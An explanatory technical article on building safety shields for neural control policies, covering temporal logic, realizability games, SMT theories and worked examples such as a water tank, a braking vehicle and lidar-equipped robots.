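# Building safety shields for neural controllers when requirements involve time and numbers

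## What a shield does, and why numbers and time make it hard to build

A shield is a component that checks each action a controller outputs and replaces the action if it would break a stated safety requirement. The controllers here are neural control policies, which are neural networks that map what a system observes to its next action. For example, a drone's policy might use its position, speed and a few distance readings to compute a heading. The drone then moves, and the policy computes the next heading from new sensor readings.

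Engineers usually train such a policy by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions and receives a numerical reward for what follows. This training does not guarantee safety. A penalty for collisions tends to make them rarer, but Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a policy acting on the best knowledge it has acquired may still pick an unsafe action. Small disturbances in the input, from noise or an attacker, can also make a well-trained policy react unexpectedly.

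A shield can be placed before or after the policy. A post-shield checks each action the policy proposes and replaces it with a safe one if it is unsafe. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of the actions that are safe in the current state, and the policy picks from that list. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines a pre-shield as a function from states to sets of actions, and a post-shield as a function from a state and an action to an action. Most of the computation is the same for both, so the choice between them is largely practical. Pre-shielding requires a learning algorithm that accepts a mask of forbidden actions, while post-shielding works with any policy, including one that is already trained. During training, however, a post-shield can make it unclear which action earned a reward, so Könighofer and colleagues advise crediting the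 reward to the action that the shield actually executed.

### From circuits to learned policies

The idea comes from hardware design. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) started from circuits too complex for model checking, which automatically proves that a design has a given property. Their example is a traffic-light controller where a highway meets a farm road. The real controller may respond to car sensors, pedestrian buttons and the weather, but only a few properties are critical. The two roads must never both have green, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green may not pass from one road to the other without a phase in which both are red. An automaton with three ordinary states (highway green, farm road green, both red) and one error state captures these properties, however complicated the controller is.

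Bloem and colleagues set two requirements for a shield. Correctness means that the controller and shield together always satisfy the properties. Minimum interference means that the shield changes the output only when necessary, and as little as possible, because the controller probably does many useful things that the properties don't cover. Earlier enforcement methods halted a faulty program or delayed its actions until they proved harmless, but neither approach works for a circuit that must produce an output every clock cycle.

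Researchers had to define "as little as possible". Bloem and colleagues allowed the shield to deviate for at most *k* consecutive steps after a violation became unavoidable. If a second violation occurred during that recovery, the shield enforced only correctness. According to *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* (2019), Wu and colleagues objected that this handled bursts of errors badly and proposed a shield that minimises the deviation separately at each step.

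Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied the method to learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017, published at a conference in 2018). In one of their tests, a simulated car learning to drive around a block was still crashing at the end of training without a shield, but never crashed with one. It is not quite settled who introduced the first shields in reinforcement learning. Könighofer and colleagues credit another paper by Könighofer and co-authors, and note that Fulton and Platzer had independently reached related ideas using a theorem prover.

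### Requirements about sequences of steps

Take a robot that must never turn left twice in a row. Nobody can check this rule by looking at a single step, so it needs a language for sequences. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which goes back to work by Amir Pnueli in 1977, is the usual one. An LTL formula describes an infinite sequence of steps, at each of which certain propositions are true and the rest false. "Next *p*" holds at a step if *p* holds at the following step. "Always *p*" holds if *p* holds at this step and every later one. There is also "*p* until *q*", which requires *q* to hold at some point and *p* to hold at every step before that. The rule for the robot, which Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, use as an illustration, becomes

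always (left → next (not left))

A shield for this rule needs two states, *free* and *just turned left*, and starts in *free*. In *free*, the shield allows every action. A left turn moves it to *just turned left*, and any other action leaves it in *free*. In *just turned left*, the shield replaces a proposed left turn with another action, such as a right turn, and returns to *free* after whatever action the robot takes. The shield must update its state based on the action the robot executed, which may differ from the one the policy proposed. If the policy proposes left four times in a row, the robot turns left, right, left, right.

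That robot meets a safety requirement but may never get anywhere. A requirement is a safety requirement if every violation shows in a finite prefix, meaning an initial stretch of the sequence after which no continuation can repair the damage. Two successive left turns complete such a prefix. Deadlines are also safety requirements, since a request that must be answered within five steps has missed its deadline if no answer has come by then. "The robot eventually reaches the charging station" is a liveness requirement. No finite record can prove a violation, because the robot might still arrive later. Shields mostly enforce safety, where there is always a last moment at which a correction still helps. For liveness they can do something weaker, such as stopping a drone from draining the battery it needs to reach its destination.

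### The game against the environment

The rule about left turns alone always leaves the robot an allowed move, because it can go straight after a left turn. This is no longer true if the robot cannot stop and must also avoid obstacles, which it detects with one sensor for the space ahead and one for the space on its right. If both sensors detect an obstacle, the robot has to turn left. If both detect an obstacle again at the next step, a second left turn breaks the rule about left turns, and going straight or turning right causes a collision.

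Reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of controllers from logical requirements, treats this situation as a game between two players. In each turn, the environment picks the sensor readings and the system responds with an action. A requirement is *realizable* if the system has a winning strategy, one that meets the requirement for every possible series of readings. The robot's requirement is unrealizable because the environment can win in two turns. No shield can enforce it until the designer changes something, for instance by adding a stop action or by assuming that the two sensors never both report an obstacle at two successive steps.

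With that assumption the requirement becomes realizable, but the resulting shield blocks some moves that the rules alone allow. Suppose there is an obstacle ahead, the right is clear, and the policy proposes a left turn after driving straight. No rule forbids this turn. But both sensors may report an obstacle at the next step, which the assumption permits because only one did so this time, and a robot that has just turned left would then have no legal move. The shield must therefore block even a first left turn unless both other directions are closed.

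The *winning region* is the set of all states and moves from which the system can still satisfy the requirement forever. Könighofer and colleagues describe the standard algorithm for computing it, which works backwards from the states that violate the requirement. The algorithm repeatedly adds every state from which the environment can reach the set collected so far, whatever action the system takes, until there are no more states to add. The remaining states are winning, and the running time grows linearly with the size of the game graph. A shield that permits exactly the moves that stay in the winning region also interferes as little as possible. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that such a shield blocks an action only when some environment consistent with the model could cause a violation afterwards.

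### What numbers do to the game

All of this assumes a finite list of states. Speeds and distances can take infinitely many values, so the obvious remedy is to divide their ranges into intervals. This can work very well for one sensor. Alshiekh and colleagues built a shield for the inflow valve of a 100-litre water tank. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and whenever the valve opens or closes, it must stay in that position for three seconds. The inflow is 1 to 2 litres a second when the valve is open, and the outflow is 0 to 1 litre a second. The requirement mentions only the levels 0 and 100, but the shield does not let the valve open above 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres a second with no outflow add 6 litres. When the tank is nearly empty, the shield opens the valve until the level reaches 4 litres. Both thresholds came from solving the game, which had 602 states.

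The result depends on cells fine enough to show where the boundary lies. If the cells were ten litres wide, the model would record only that the level is somewhere between 70 and 80. In the model, the level could then cross into the next cell during any second of inflow, so three seconds could take it from the 70s through the 80s and 90s to an overflow. A shield built on this model must block opening the valve from 70 litres upwards, although the level in a real tank at 70 litres could not rise beyond 76. The shield is still safe, but it overrides many harmless actions.

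Picking a cut point by hand carries a different risk, because the right distance depends on speed and no single distance is right for a machine that changes speed. The only information the simulated car's shield received about the walls was which side of the car had a wall within 60 pixels. The car moved 3 pixels a step and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees a step, so a quarter turn took it about 23 pixels forward (ignoring the car's length). Sixty pixels therefore left plenty of room. A car moving 9 pixels a step with the same limit on turning would need about 69 pixels, so the same threshold would let it hit the wall.

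Finer cells are the natural solution, but with several sensors there are soon too many to handle. Dividing each of six readings into 100 intervals gives 100⁶, or 10¹², cells, even without the actions or the memory that the temporal rule needs. Könighofer and colleagues say current methods can handle billions of states, roughly a thousandth of that number. Ten intervals per reading would give a manageable million cells, but would bring back the coarseness that caused the problem in the water tank example.

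A shield is harder to build when a requirement compares numbers from different steps. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) studies limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) for a vehicle whose state is its position on a grid. Speed depends on two successive positions, acceleration on three and jerk on four. A requirement over *k* + 1 successive positions takes time of order |*S*|ᵏ⁺¹ · |*A*| to solve, where |*S*| is the number of grid positions and |*A*| the number of actions. With 10,000 positions, a limit on acceleration involves 10¹² combinations of positions.

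Most of those combinations never occur, because a vehicle can reach only nearby positions in one step. If it can reach at most *B* positions, and at most *B* positions lead to any given one, the computation falls to |*S*| · *B*ᵏ · |*A*|. For *B* = 25, the 10¹² combinations shrink to about six million. Cano and colleagues reduced the computation further by solving the lower-order limits first and discarding every situation already lost at that stage. On a grid of 541 by 121 positions, this took 24.3 seconds, while two methods without the staging failed to finish in a minute. Much of the reduction depended on the particular limits, though. The early stages removed about nine tenths of the candidates in that run, but when Cano and colleagues let the vehicle go faster and loosened the limits, those stages removed nothing and all three methods ran out of time.

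### Conditions in place of cells

The alternative is to leave the numbers as they are and reason about the conditions the requirement places on them. This uses three concepts from logic. A *theory* is a fixed mathematical domain with its operations and relations, such as linear arithmetic over the integers or the reals. A *literal* is an atomic condition in a theory, such as "the level is below 100" or "the speed is at most 3", or the negation of one. An *SMT solver* (short for satisfiability modulo theories) is a program that searches for values that satisfy a logical formula over a theory, and either returns them or reports that none exist.

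For the water tank, let *h* be the level when the valve opens, and let *a*, *b* and *c* be the net gains over the next three seconds, each between 0 and 2 litres. The designer can ask a solver for values with *h* ≤ 93 and *h* + *a* + *b* + *c* ≥ 100. None exist, since the sum cannot exceed 99. This one result covers every real number up to 93. If the first condition were *h* ≤ 94, the solver would return *h* = 94 and a gain of 2 litres in every second. The level must therefore be below 94 litres when the valve opens, and this limit is exact because the method doesn't divide the levels into a grid.

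A solver can also supply the correction. Rodríguez and colleagues give an example in which the integer output *y* must be greater than both 2 and the current integer input *x*. When *x* = 5, the policy proposes *y* = 4. This is not greater than *x*, so the solver can return 6 instead.

A solver alone decides one formula at a time, but "always" covers infinitely many steps, and the game still has infinitely many moves when the players pick numbers. Rodríguez and colleagues combined the two tools in LTL modulo theories, which keeps the temporal operators and replaces LTL's propositions with literals.

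### Why not verify the network instead?

Another route to safety is to prove that the network itself never proposes an unsafe action. Researchers have built tools for this, and some combine verification with a shield. But such a proof covers only one set of weights, requires access to them, and must be redone after retraining. A shield needs only the observations and the proposed actions, so one shield can serve many versions of a policy, including a policy bought from a supplier who keeps the weights secret. Rodríguez and colleagues add that shielding usually takes less computation than verification. Bloem and colleagues had earlier suggested that shields could also simplify certification, because an inspector would examine a small shield instead of a large design. These advantages last as long as the machine and the meaning of its inputs and outputs stay the same. A policy moved to a heavier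 vehicle with longer braking distances needs a new shield.

However, the guarantee covers only the written requirement, and only under the written assumptions. Könighofer and colleagues write that it is "always relative to the world model". A shield can keep a drone out of every state that the model labels a collision, but if the camera software mistakes a wall for open sky, the shield works from the wrong state. In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, if the environment ever does something the model rules out, the system counts as having won the game, and the shield permits every action from then on. If the model of a water tank rules out an inflow of 3 litres a second, the tank loses its protection the first time the inflow reaches that rate.

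Alshiekh and colleagues called the need for a model the main downside of their method, and argued that any method that forbids actions based on the state of the environment must also need one. Nine years later, this need is still a large part of why few practitioners use shields. Pranger and Könighofer attribute the low use to a lack of software, which they set out to supply, and to the effort of modelling, which their tool automates only for a family of small grid worlds. For other environments, someone still has to write the requirement and the model by hand.

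## Writing the safety requirement with time and numbers

A requirement usually starts as a sentence, such as "slow down on slippery ground", and the engineer has to turn it into a formula that a solver can process. In *Boolean Abstractions for Realizability Modulo Theories (Extended version)*, Rodríguez and Sánchez (2023) build the formulas of LTL modulo theories from literals. The simplest formula is a single literal, such as speed ≤ 3. Larger formulas combine smaller ones with "not", "and", "or", "next" and "until".

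The other operators are abbreviations. "Eventually *p*" is short for "true until *p*", and "always *p*" is short for "not eventually not *p*". The arrow in *p* → *q* is short for "not *p*, or *q*", so the formula is true whenever *p* is false.

### How numbers become true or false

A *trace* in this logic is an infinite sequence of assignments, each giving every variable a value. To evaluate a formula on a trace, we first evaluate each literal at each step, using only the numbers from that step. This gives a sequence of true and false values for each literal, and the temporal operators apply to these sequences exactly as in LTL.

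Suppose a robot that has moved faster than 10 must slow to 5 or less at the next step. The table shows whether this rule holds at each of the first five steps of a trace.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| speed | 8 | 12 | 4 | 11 | 7 |
| speed > 10 | false | true | false | true | false |
| speed ≤ 5 | false | false | true | false | false |
| speed > 10 → next (speed ≤ 5) | true | true | true | false | true |

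At step 1 the speed is above 10, so the speed at step 2 must be at most 5, and the row for speed ≤ 5 is "true" there. The speed is above 10 again at step 3, but the robot only slows to 7, so the same row is "false" at step 4. This violation makes the formula with "always" in front false on this trace.

A literal may compare the speed with a constant or with a distance measured at the same step. Rodríguez and Sánchez don't allow literals that link values at different steps, such as "the next speed is at most half the current speed". *Linear Temporal Logic Modulo Theories over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Geatti, Gianola and Gigante, 2022) allows literals to mention next values, but a search for a trace that satisfies such a formula may then run forever if no such trace exists.

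### Three requirements for a robot

Rodríguez and Sánchez, in *SafeTap*, list requirements for a simulated four-legged robot whose speed has 16 levels. One of them limits the speed on slippery ground:

always (terrain = slippery → speed ≤ 3)

This rule applies to each step separately, so a trace with slippery ground and speed 5 at step 0 violates it immediately, even if the robot slows to 2 at step 1.

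Their list also includes a cooldown after high speed. If "after" means the very next step, this is the rule from the table, which spans two steps:

always (speed > 10 → next (speed ≤ 5))

But "after" could also mean "at some later time", in which case the formula uses "eventually" instead of "next". The rule is then a liveness requirement, which sets no limit on how long the robot can take to slow down. To give the robot some time but keep the rule a safety requirement, the engineer has to add a deadline. For a deadline of two steps, the right-hand side becomes "next (speed ≤ 5), or next next (speed ≤ 5)".

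The third rule concerns a wheeled robot. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, equipped a simulated one with lidar, which measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along a fixed set of beams. The robot must not turn right if its body would hit something as it swings round. For each beam *i*, Kim and colleagues computed a limit *Tᵢ* in advance from the robot's shape and its largest possible turn. With *dᵢ* for the measured distance and positive values of *turn* for right turns, the rule is, for every beam *i*,

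always (*dᵢ* ≤ *Tᵢ* → turn ≤ 0)

The formulas don't show which variables the environment controls and which the system controls, so the designer has to list this separately. Terrain and the distances *dᵢ* are environment variables, because the shield can only read them. Speed and turn are system variables. The limits *Tᵢ* are constants, so they are neither.

The rules above apply to the robot's commanded speed, which the shield can set, and not to its measured speed, which the shield can't. If a designer lists the measured speed as a system variable, the synthesis tool will treat a drop from 12 to 4 in one step as possible, however weak the robot's brakes are. The same problem arises with the rule "always (battery ≥ 2)". The rule is unrealizable if the battery level is an environment variable, because the environment can set it to 1. Making the level a system variable makes the rule trivially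 realizable, but by a strategy that sets the battery to full at every step, which a real shield can't do.

### Choosing a theory

The theory determines which operations a literal may contain and whether the tools are certain to finish. A class of formulas is *decidable* if some algorithm gives the correct yes-or-no answer for every formula in the class after finitely many steps.

Boolean abstraction translates a requirement with numbers into an LTL requirement. To do this, it repeatedly checks whether some input lets the system produce certain combinations of true and false literals but not others. A combination is out of reach if every possible output fails to produce it, so the check has the form "there exist inputs such that, for all outputs, ...". The method needs formulas of this form to be decidable in the theory being used. Rodríguez and Sánchez proved that if they are, realizability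 for LTL modulo that theory is also decidable.

| Theory | What literals can contain | Example | Are "there exist, for all" formulas decidable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear integer arithmetic | whole numbers, sums, multiplication by constants | 2 · speed + 1 ≤ distance, in whole units | yes |
| Linear real arithmetic | the same operations on real numbers | turn + 0.5 · speed ≤ 1.2 | yes |
| Nonlinear real arithmetic | products of variables as well | speed² ≤ 2 · braking · distance | yes |
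| Nonlinear integer arithmetic | products of whole-number variables | rows · columns ≤ boxes | no |
| Arrays | lists of values, with conditions on positions | every reading in the scan is at least 0.5 | only for restricted formulas |
| Fixed-width bitvectors | numbers with a fixed count of bits, and operations on single bits | bits 10 to 13 of the action, read as a number, are at most 3 | yes |

Linear arithmetic covers thresholds, sums and fixed ratios, which is enough for many requirements. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so stating that relation exactly requires nonlinear real arithmetic. In the table's example, the distance the robot must keep varies with its speed, quadrupling when the speed doubles, so the designer doesn't have to pick a single cut point for all speeds.

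A general method can decide formulas with products of variables over the reals, but not over the integers. For the reals, Alfred Tarski found a method that rewrites any formula containing "there exists" or "for all" into an equivalent one without them. For example, it rewrites "there exists a *y* with *y*² = *x*" as *x* ≥ 0. Over the integers, the same formula means that *x* is a perfect square, which no finite combination of polynomial comparisons in *x* alone can express. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a whole-number solution. This rules out a general method for nonlinear integer arithmetic, although a solver may still settle many individual formulas. A general method does exist for linear integer arithmetic, which has no products of variables, and D. W. Cooper published one in 1972.

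Tarski's method covers only polynomials, but the rules for a robot that turns contain sines and cosines. In Kim and colleagues' rule for moving forward, the robot first turns by an angle *a* and then drives. A beam that hit an obstacle at distance *d* and angle *θ* now points at *θ* − *a* relative to the robot. If *d* · |cos(*θ* − *a*)| is at most half the robot's width, the obstacle lies in its path, and the forward step plus a fixed offset must stay below *d* · |sin(*θ* − *a*)|. Since the system chooses *a*, the rule contains the sine and cosine of a variable. The system can instead choose two numbers *c* and *s* with *c*² + *s*² = 1, which stand for the cosine and sine of *a*. Then cos(*θ* − *a*) equals *c* · cos *θ* + *s* · sin *θ*, where cos *θ* and sin *θ* are constants. The sine expands similarly, so the rule contains only sums and products.

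Arrays are useful when the number of readings varies or is very large. They are unnecessary for a robot with a few dozen beams, because the designer can write one literal per beam. Unrestricted formulas about arrays are undecidable, but Bradley, Manna and Sipma (2005), in *What's Decidable About Arrays?*, identified a decidable part, the array property fragment, which Rodríguez and colleagues name among the theories their shields can use. Its formulas have the form "for all positions that satisfy a simple condition, the values there have this property". For example, an engineer can require that readings never decrease along the list by writing "for all *i* ≤ *j*, reading *i* is at most reading *j*". The fragment excludes arithmetic on such positions, so "neighbouring readings differ by at most 0.2", which needs position *i* + 1, is outside it.

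Bitvectors are always decidable, because a variable with *k* bits has only 2ᵏ values and an algorithm could in principle try them all. But the four-legged robot's action takes 17 bits and its sensor input takes 20, which makes about 137 billion combinations at a single step.

Bitvector arithmetic also differs from ordinary arithmetic because results wrap round. With four bits, 15 + 1 = 0. Suppose a designer wants the speed to stay at least 2 below the distance to an obstacle, and writes speed + 2 ≤ distance. At speed 14 the left side is 16, which wraps round to 0, so the literal is true at every distance. At distance 6, the rule would then forbid a robot from moving at speed 5 but allow it to move at speed 14. Adding the condition speed ≤ 13 prevents this error.

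Computing time is a weaker reason to prefer one theory over another, at least between integers and reals. Rodríguez and Sánchez ran their abstraction on the same artificial requirements with both theories. With six literals it took 679 seconds over the integers and 723 over the reals, but with four literals it was faster over the reals.

### The same requirement over integers and reals

The theory can also decide whether a shield exists at all. Rodríguez and Sánchez use a requirement with one environment variable *x* and one system variable *y*. If *x* is below 2, the next *y* must be above 1. If *x* is at least 2, *y* must be below *x* at the same step. As a formula, this is

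always ((*x* < 2 → next (*y* > 1)) and (*x* ≥ 2 → *y* < *x*))

The environment wins in two moves when the variables are integers. It first plays *x* = 1, so the system must pick a *y* above 1 at the second step. It then plays *x* = 2, so the system must also pick a *y* below 2 at the second step. No integer lies between 1 and 2, so the system loses whatever it did at the first step. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, use the same requirement to show how a solver can find such winning moves automatically.

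Over the reals, the system wins by playing *y* = 1.5 at every step, regardless of *x*. This is always above 1, and it is below *x* whenever *x* is at least 2.

The verdict over the integers depends on one strict inequality. If the second rule required *y* ≤ *x* instead of *y* < *x*, then *y* = 2 would work at every step in both theories.

Which verdict matters depends on the values the machine accepts. Suppose *y* is the setting of a motor that accepts only whole numbers, but the designer chose the reals because they seemed more general. The realizability check succeeds and the shield outputs 1.5. The motor then rounds this to 1, which breaks the first rule, or to 2, which breaks the second when *x* = 2. If the motor accepts half steps, counting in whole units would lead the designer to give up on a requirement the motor can meet. The designer could still use integers by counting in half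 steps, so that 1.5 becomes 3.

### Errors that a solver cannot see

A solver checks a formula against a theory, and has no access to the sentence the engineer had in mind. Even specialists can write a formula that doesn't match the sentence. Kim and colleagues introduce their notation with a deliberately simple agent at position *x* on a line, which moves by *a* to *x* + *a* and must never go below zero. They encode this as

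*x* < 1 → not (*a* < −1)

At *x* = 0.5 this formula permits *a* = −1, which takes the agent to −0.5. At *x* = 3 it permits *a* = −10. If the agent can't move more than 1 per step, the formula forbids nothing. The correct literal is *x* + *a* ≥ 0. A realizability check doesn't reveal the error, because an agent that stands still satisfies the faulty formula at every position.

A solver can expose this kind of error if the engineer also writes the intention in another form. Given the faulty formula together with *x* ≥ 0 and *x* + *a* < 0, it would return values such as *x* = 0.5 and *a* = −1. This check only compares the two formulas, so it misses any misunderstanding they share.

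Misplaced brackets can be just as harmful. The rule against right turns means "if there is a beam with too short a reading, don't turn right". If the engineer instead writes "there is a beam for which a short reading implies no right turn", one beam with a clear view makes the whole formula true, and the robot may turn into a wall that another beam has detected. Kim and colleagues print their rule without the brackets that would exclude this second interpretation, although their explanation makes clear that they mean the first.

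Wrong units are harder to spot because the formula looks correct. The solver works with numbers without units, so if the engineer means half a metre and the sensor reports centimetres, the literal distance ≤ 0.5 becomes true only half a centimetre from the wall. The requirement is still realizable and the shield enforces it, but the robot crashes.

A sensor may also measure less than a variable's name suggests. For example, *dᵢ* is the distance along one beam, though the engineer may think of it as the distance to the nearest obstacle. Two beams 15 degrees apart are about 26 centimetres apart at a distance of one metre, so a chair leg fits easily between them. Kim and colleagues ran into this problem in their tests. They made a trained policy dangerous by withholding the lidar readings from it, and it collided in 78% of runs. With their full shield, which did receive the readings, about 1%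 of runs still ended in a collision. They attribute these collisions to the robot's partial view of its surroundings and say that more beams would prevent them.

Other errors come from missing rules. The two rules for the four-legged robot above don't stop it from jumping on slippery ground at speed 3. Such gaps often appear only when the machine runs. When Kim and colleagues gave the dangerous policy a shield with only collision rules, the collisions stopped, but the robot reached its target in only 40% of runs. In many of the others, it swung back and forth until time ran out. Adding a rule against repeating the same action in the same place within a certain number of steps raised the success rate to 47%.

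Assumptions about the environment need to be checked as carefully as the rules. A requirement with assumptions has the form "assumptions → guarantees", so the guarantees no longer have to hold once an assumption fails, as with the water tank. In *SafeTap*, Rodríguez and Sánchez give the example of assuming that the slope reading changes by at most two levels between steps. A robot that steps off a kerb could break this assumption. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because no trace satisfies them and so every requirement becomes realizable, though a solver can at least detect the contradiction.

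The tool can't detect an assumption that is consistent but false. Over the integers, the designer could make the requirement on *x* and *y* realizable by assuming that *x* never goes from below 2 to exactly 2. After any *x* below 2, the next *x* would then be either below 2 or at least 3, and *y* = 2 would be legal in both cases, so the tool would report that the requirement is realizable. But if *x* is a sensor reading that rises by one unit at a time, it will pass from 1 to 2 in ordinary use, and the shield will then have no legal value of *y* to output.

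## Modelling how the system moves

A vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 12 m away. Its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s every second. The policy proposes holding the speed, and the shield calculates where the vehicle will be at the next step, half a second later. It will have covered 5 m, leaving 7 m to the obstacle. A shield that checks only for a collision at the next position therefore accepts the action, which makes a crash unavoidable. The vehicle needs 10 m to stop from 10 m/s, so even with full braking over the remaining 7 m, it hits the obstacle at about 5.5 m/s.

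This shield would accept the same action once more, because the vehicle would still be 2 m short of the obstacle afterwards. It would reject holding the speed only at 2 m, when no action can prevent a collision, because the vehicle travels 4.4 m in half a second even under full braking.

### The distance needed to stop

A vehicle with speed *v* and deceleration *b* stops after *v*/*b* seconds. Its speed falls evenly from *v* to zero, so it averages *v*/2 on the way and covers *v*²/(2*b*). To stop before an obstacle at distance *d*, it needs

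*d* ≥ *v*²/(2*b*)

The shield has to apply this condition to the state after the proposed action. At 12 m the vehicle satisfies it with 2 m to spare, but another half second at the same speed would break it. If the action is an acceleration *a* that lasts *τ* seconds, the new speed is *v* + *aτ* and the new distance is *d* − *vτ* − *aτ*²/2. The shield accepts the action if

*d* − *vτ* − *aτ*²/2 ≥ (*v* + *aτ*)²/(2*b*)

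With the numbers above, this holds for any deceleration between about 2.9 m/s² and the full 5 m/s², so the policy may still brake fairly gently.

A shield that enforces this condition always has a legal action available, because full braking reduces both sides of *d* ≥ *v*²/(2*b*) by the same amount. After half a second of full braking from 12 m, the vehicle has 7.6 m left and needs 5.6 m to stop, so the margin is still 2 m. The states that satisfy the condition form a control-invariant set, meaning that from every state in the set, some action keeps the system inside it. A later section covers other ways to compute such sets.

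The condition contains *v*², so it is nonlinear. A designer who wants to stay within linear arithmetic can give the vehicle a few fixed speeds and write one constant for each, such as "at 10 m/s, *d* ≥ 10". Replacing the curve with a straight line above it is riskier. For speeds up to 20 m/s, the rule *d* ≥ 2*v* leaves at least the stopping distance. A vehicle travelling at 20 m/s with 40 m left satisfies this rule, but after one second of full braking it is at 15 m/s with 22.5 m left, and the rule requires 30 m. The vehicle can still stop in time, but no action satisfies the rule, so the shield has nothing to output. The rule *d* ≥ 4*v* avoids this problem, but it requires 40 m at 10 m/s, where 10 m is enough to stop.

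Looking one step ahead is enough for a machine that can stop immediately. In Kim and colleagues' example from the previous section, the agent on a line can always choose *a* = 0 at the next step, so it only needs to satisfy *x* + *a* ≥ 0. If no step is longer than 1, the rule "if *x* is below 1, *a* is at least 0" would also be safe, but it would block a harmless move of −0.3 from *x* = 0.5.

### The previous-value operator

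Suppose the designer gives a synthesis tool the requirement "always *d* ≥ *v*²/(2*b*)". Distance and speed are sensor readings, so they are environment variables. The environment can therefore violate the requirement immediately by setting *d* to zero while the vehicle is moving. The battery level in the previous section had the same problem. The tool needs a description of how these readings change that links their values at different steps.

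Rodríguez, Gorostiaga and Sánchez, in *Counter Example Guided Reactive Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, do this with an operator that refers to a variable's previous value, written here as "prev". At any step, prev *x* is the value *x* had one step earlier, and at the very first step it is a default value. The designer can now add the assumption that, from the second step on,

*v* = prev *v* + *τ* · prev *a*

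and a similar one for the distance. The operator also works in inequalities. One of their examples is |prev *v* − *v*| ≤ 30, which limits how far a speed can change between steps. Without the operator, a controller can remember whether *x* was odd at the previous step, but not the value of *x*.

This extra power makes realizability undecidable in general, because formulas can now describe any computation. Marvin Minsky proved in the 1960s that a program can carry out any computation with two whole-number counters and three instructions: add one to a counter, subtract one from it, or jump to another line if it is zero. With the previous-value operator, a formula can describe each line of such a program exactly, for example "if the previous line was 4 and prev *x* was above zero, then *x* = prev *x* − 1 and the line is now 5". If the designer also requires that the program never reach its last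 line, the system can meet this requirement only if the program runs forever. It follows from Alan Turing's work of 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it runs forever.

The class as a whole is undecidable, but many formulas in it are easy. For "always *y* > prev *x*", the system only has to store *x* and output a larger number at the next step.

### Statements about regions

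Kim and colleagues define the anticipation fragment, a class of requirements that do not need the operator. In this fragment, the next value of the environment variable must be a computable function of the current state and action. The variable must also appear only in literals that contain no other variable, so *x* < 10 qualifies but *x* < *y* does not. A literal about the next state can then be rewritten as one about the current state. For example, "next (*x* ≥ 0)" becomes *x* + *a* ≥ 0.

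Their main example is a robot on a line that must not return to a region for *i* steps after being there. They divide the line into finitely many intervals. For each interval *r*, the rule is

always (*x* in *r* → *x* not in *r* at any of the next *i* steps)

The assumption about motion was originally *x* = prev *x* + prev *a*. Since the rule mentions only regions, Kim and colleagues replace this equation with one statement per region:

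always (*x* + *a* in *r* → next (*x* in *r*))

In an example of the rewritten version, a 3 m track has three regions, A (0 to 1 m), B (1 to 2 m) and C (2 to 3 m), and *i* is 2. The robot must visit three different regions in any three successive steps, so it must cycle through them in the order A, B, C or the reverse. If it can move up to 2 m per step, it can do this by repeating the moves +1 m, +1 m and −2 m. These moves work from any point in the regions, so the tool doesn't need the robot's exact position and correctly reports that the requirement is realizable.

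### What the regions leave out

Suppose the robot can move at most 1.2 m per step. It can still meet the requirement, for instance by visiting 0.9, 1.5 and 2.1 m and then returning to 0.9 m. But in the rewritten game, a move to 2.1 m guarantees only that the next *x* lies somewhere in C, so the environment can choose 2.9 m. From there the robot can get back only as far as 1.7 m, which is in B. It cannot reach A, and it may neither stay in C nor return to B, where it has just been. The tool therefore reports that the requirement is unrealizable, although the real robot can meet it from any starting point on the track.

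This error can't make a shield unsafe. Every real motion of the robot satisfies the rewritten statements, so a strategy that wins against the more powerful environment also wins in reality. The designer can trust the verdict "realizable", but "unrealizable" may mean only that the regions are too coarse.

Smaller regions help. With cells 20 cm long, the environment can move the robot by less than 20 cm, and the robot can aim for the cell just above 2 m, from which a 1.2 m move always takes it back into A. The rule still refers to A, B and C. But the closer the limit is to 1 m, the smaller the cells must be. A limit of 1.01 m requires 300 cells, each 1 cm long, and every extra cell adds literals to the requirement.

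The loss is worse for the braking vehicle. If the requirement is only that *d* stays above zero, the rewritten version tracks whether the next distance is above zero but not the speed. However early the vehicle brakes, the environment can respond with a distance of 10 cm and a speed of 10 m/s. Including the literal *d* ≥ *v*²/(2*b*) in the requirement solves the problem, since full braking preserves it. This literal contains two changing variables, so it lies outside the conditions above, although Kim and colleagues expect that a similar rewriting can handle such cases. The substitution used for the stopping condition makes that possible here, but the designer has then worked out the safe set by hand and the tool only confirms it.

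Kim and colleagues conclude that realizability is decidable throughout the anticipation fragment. This can't be true of the original requirements if the two conditions are the only ones. The two-counter program also meets them if the counters are environment variables and the system's actions are the amounts added to each, because the next values follow from the current ones and the program only compares counters with zero. A rewriting that always preserved the verdict would therefore solve Turing's halting problem. The rewritten requirement is decidable, but its verdict may differ from the original's. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their check is cautious in a related way, since it requires a safe action in every state, including states that a shielded robot could never reach.

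### Correcting the environment's memory

Rodríguez and colleagues show the same effect with a value that must fall at every step. Whenever *x* is negative, the system's next *y* must be at least the next *x*, and whenever *x* is zero or more, the current *y* must be below the current *x*. An unrestricted environment wins by playing −1 and then 1. The assumption *x* < prev *x* rules this out, so the requirement becomes realizable. But if a new environment variable *z* replaces prev *x*, the assumption becomes *x* < *z*. The environment can satisfy this by choosing a large *z* at every step, so it can win with −1 and 1 again.

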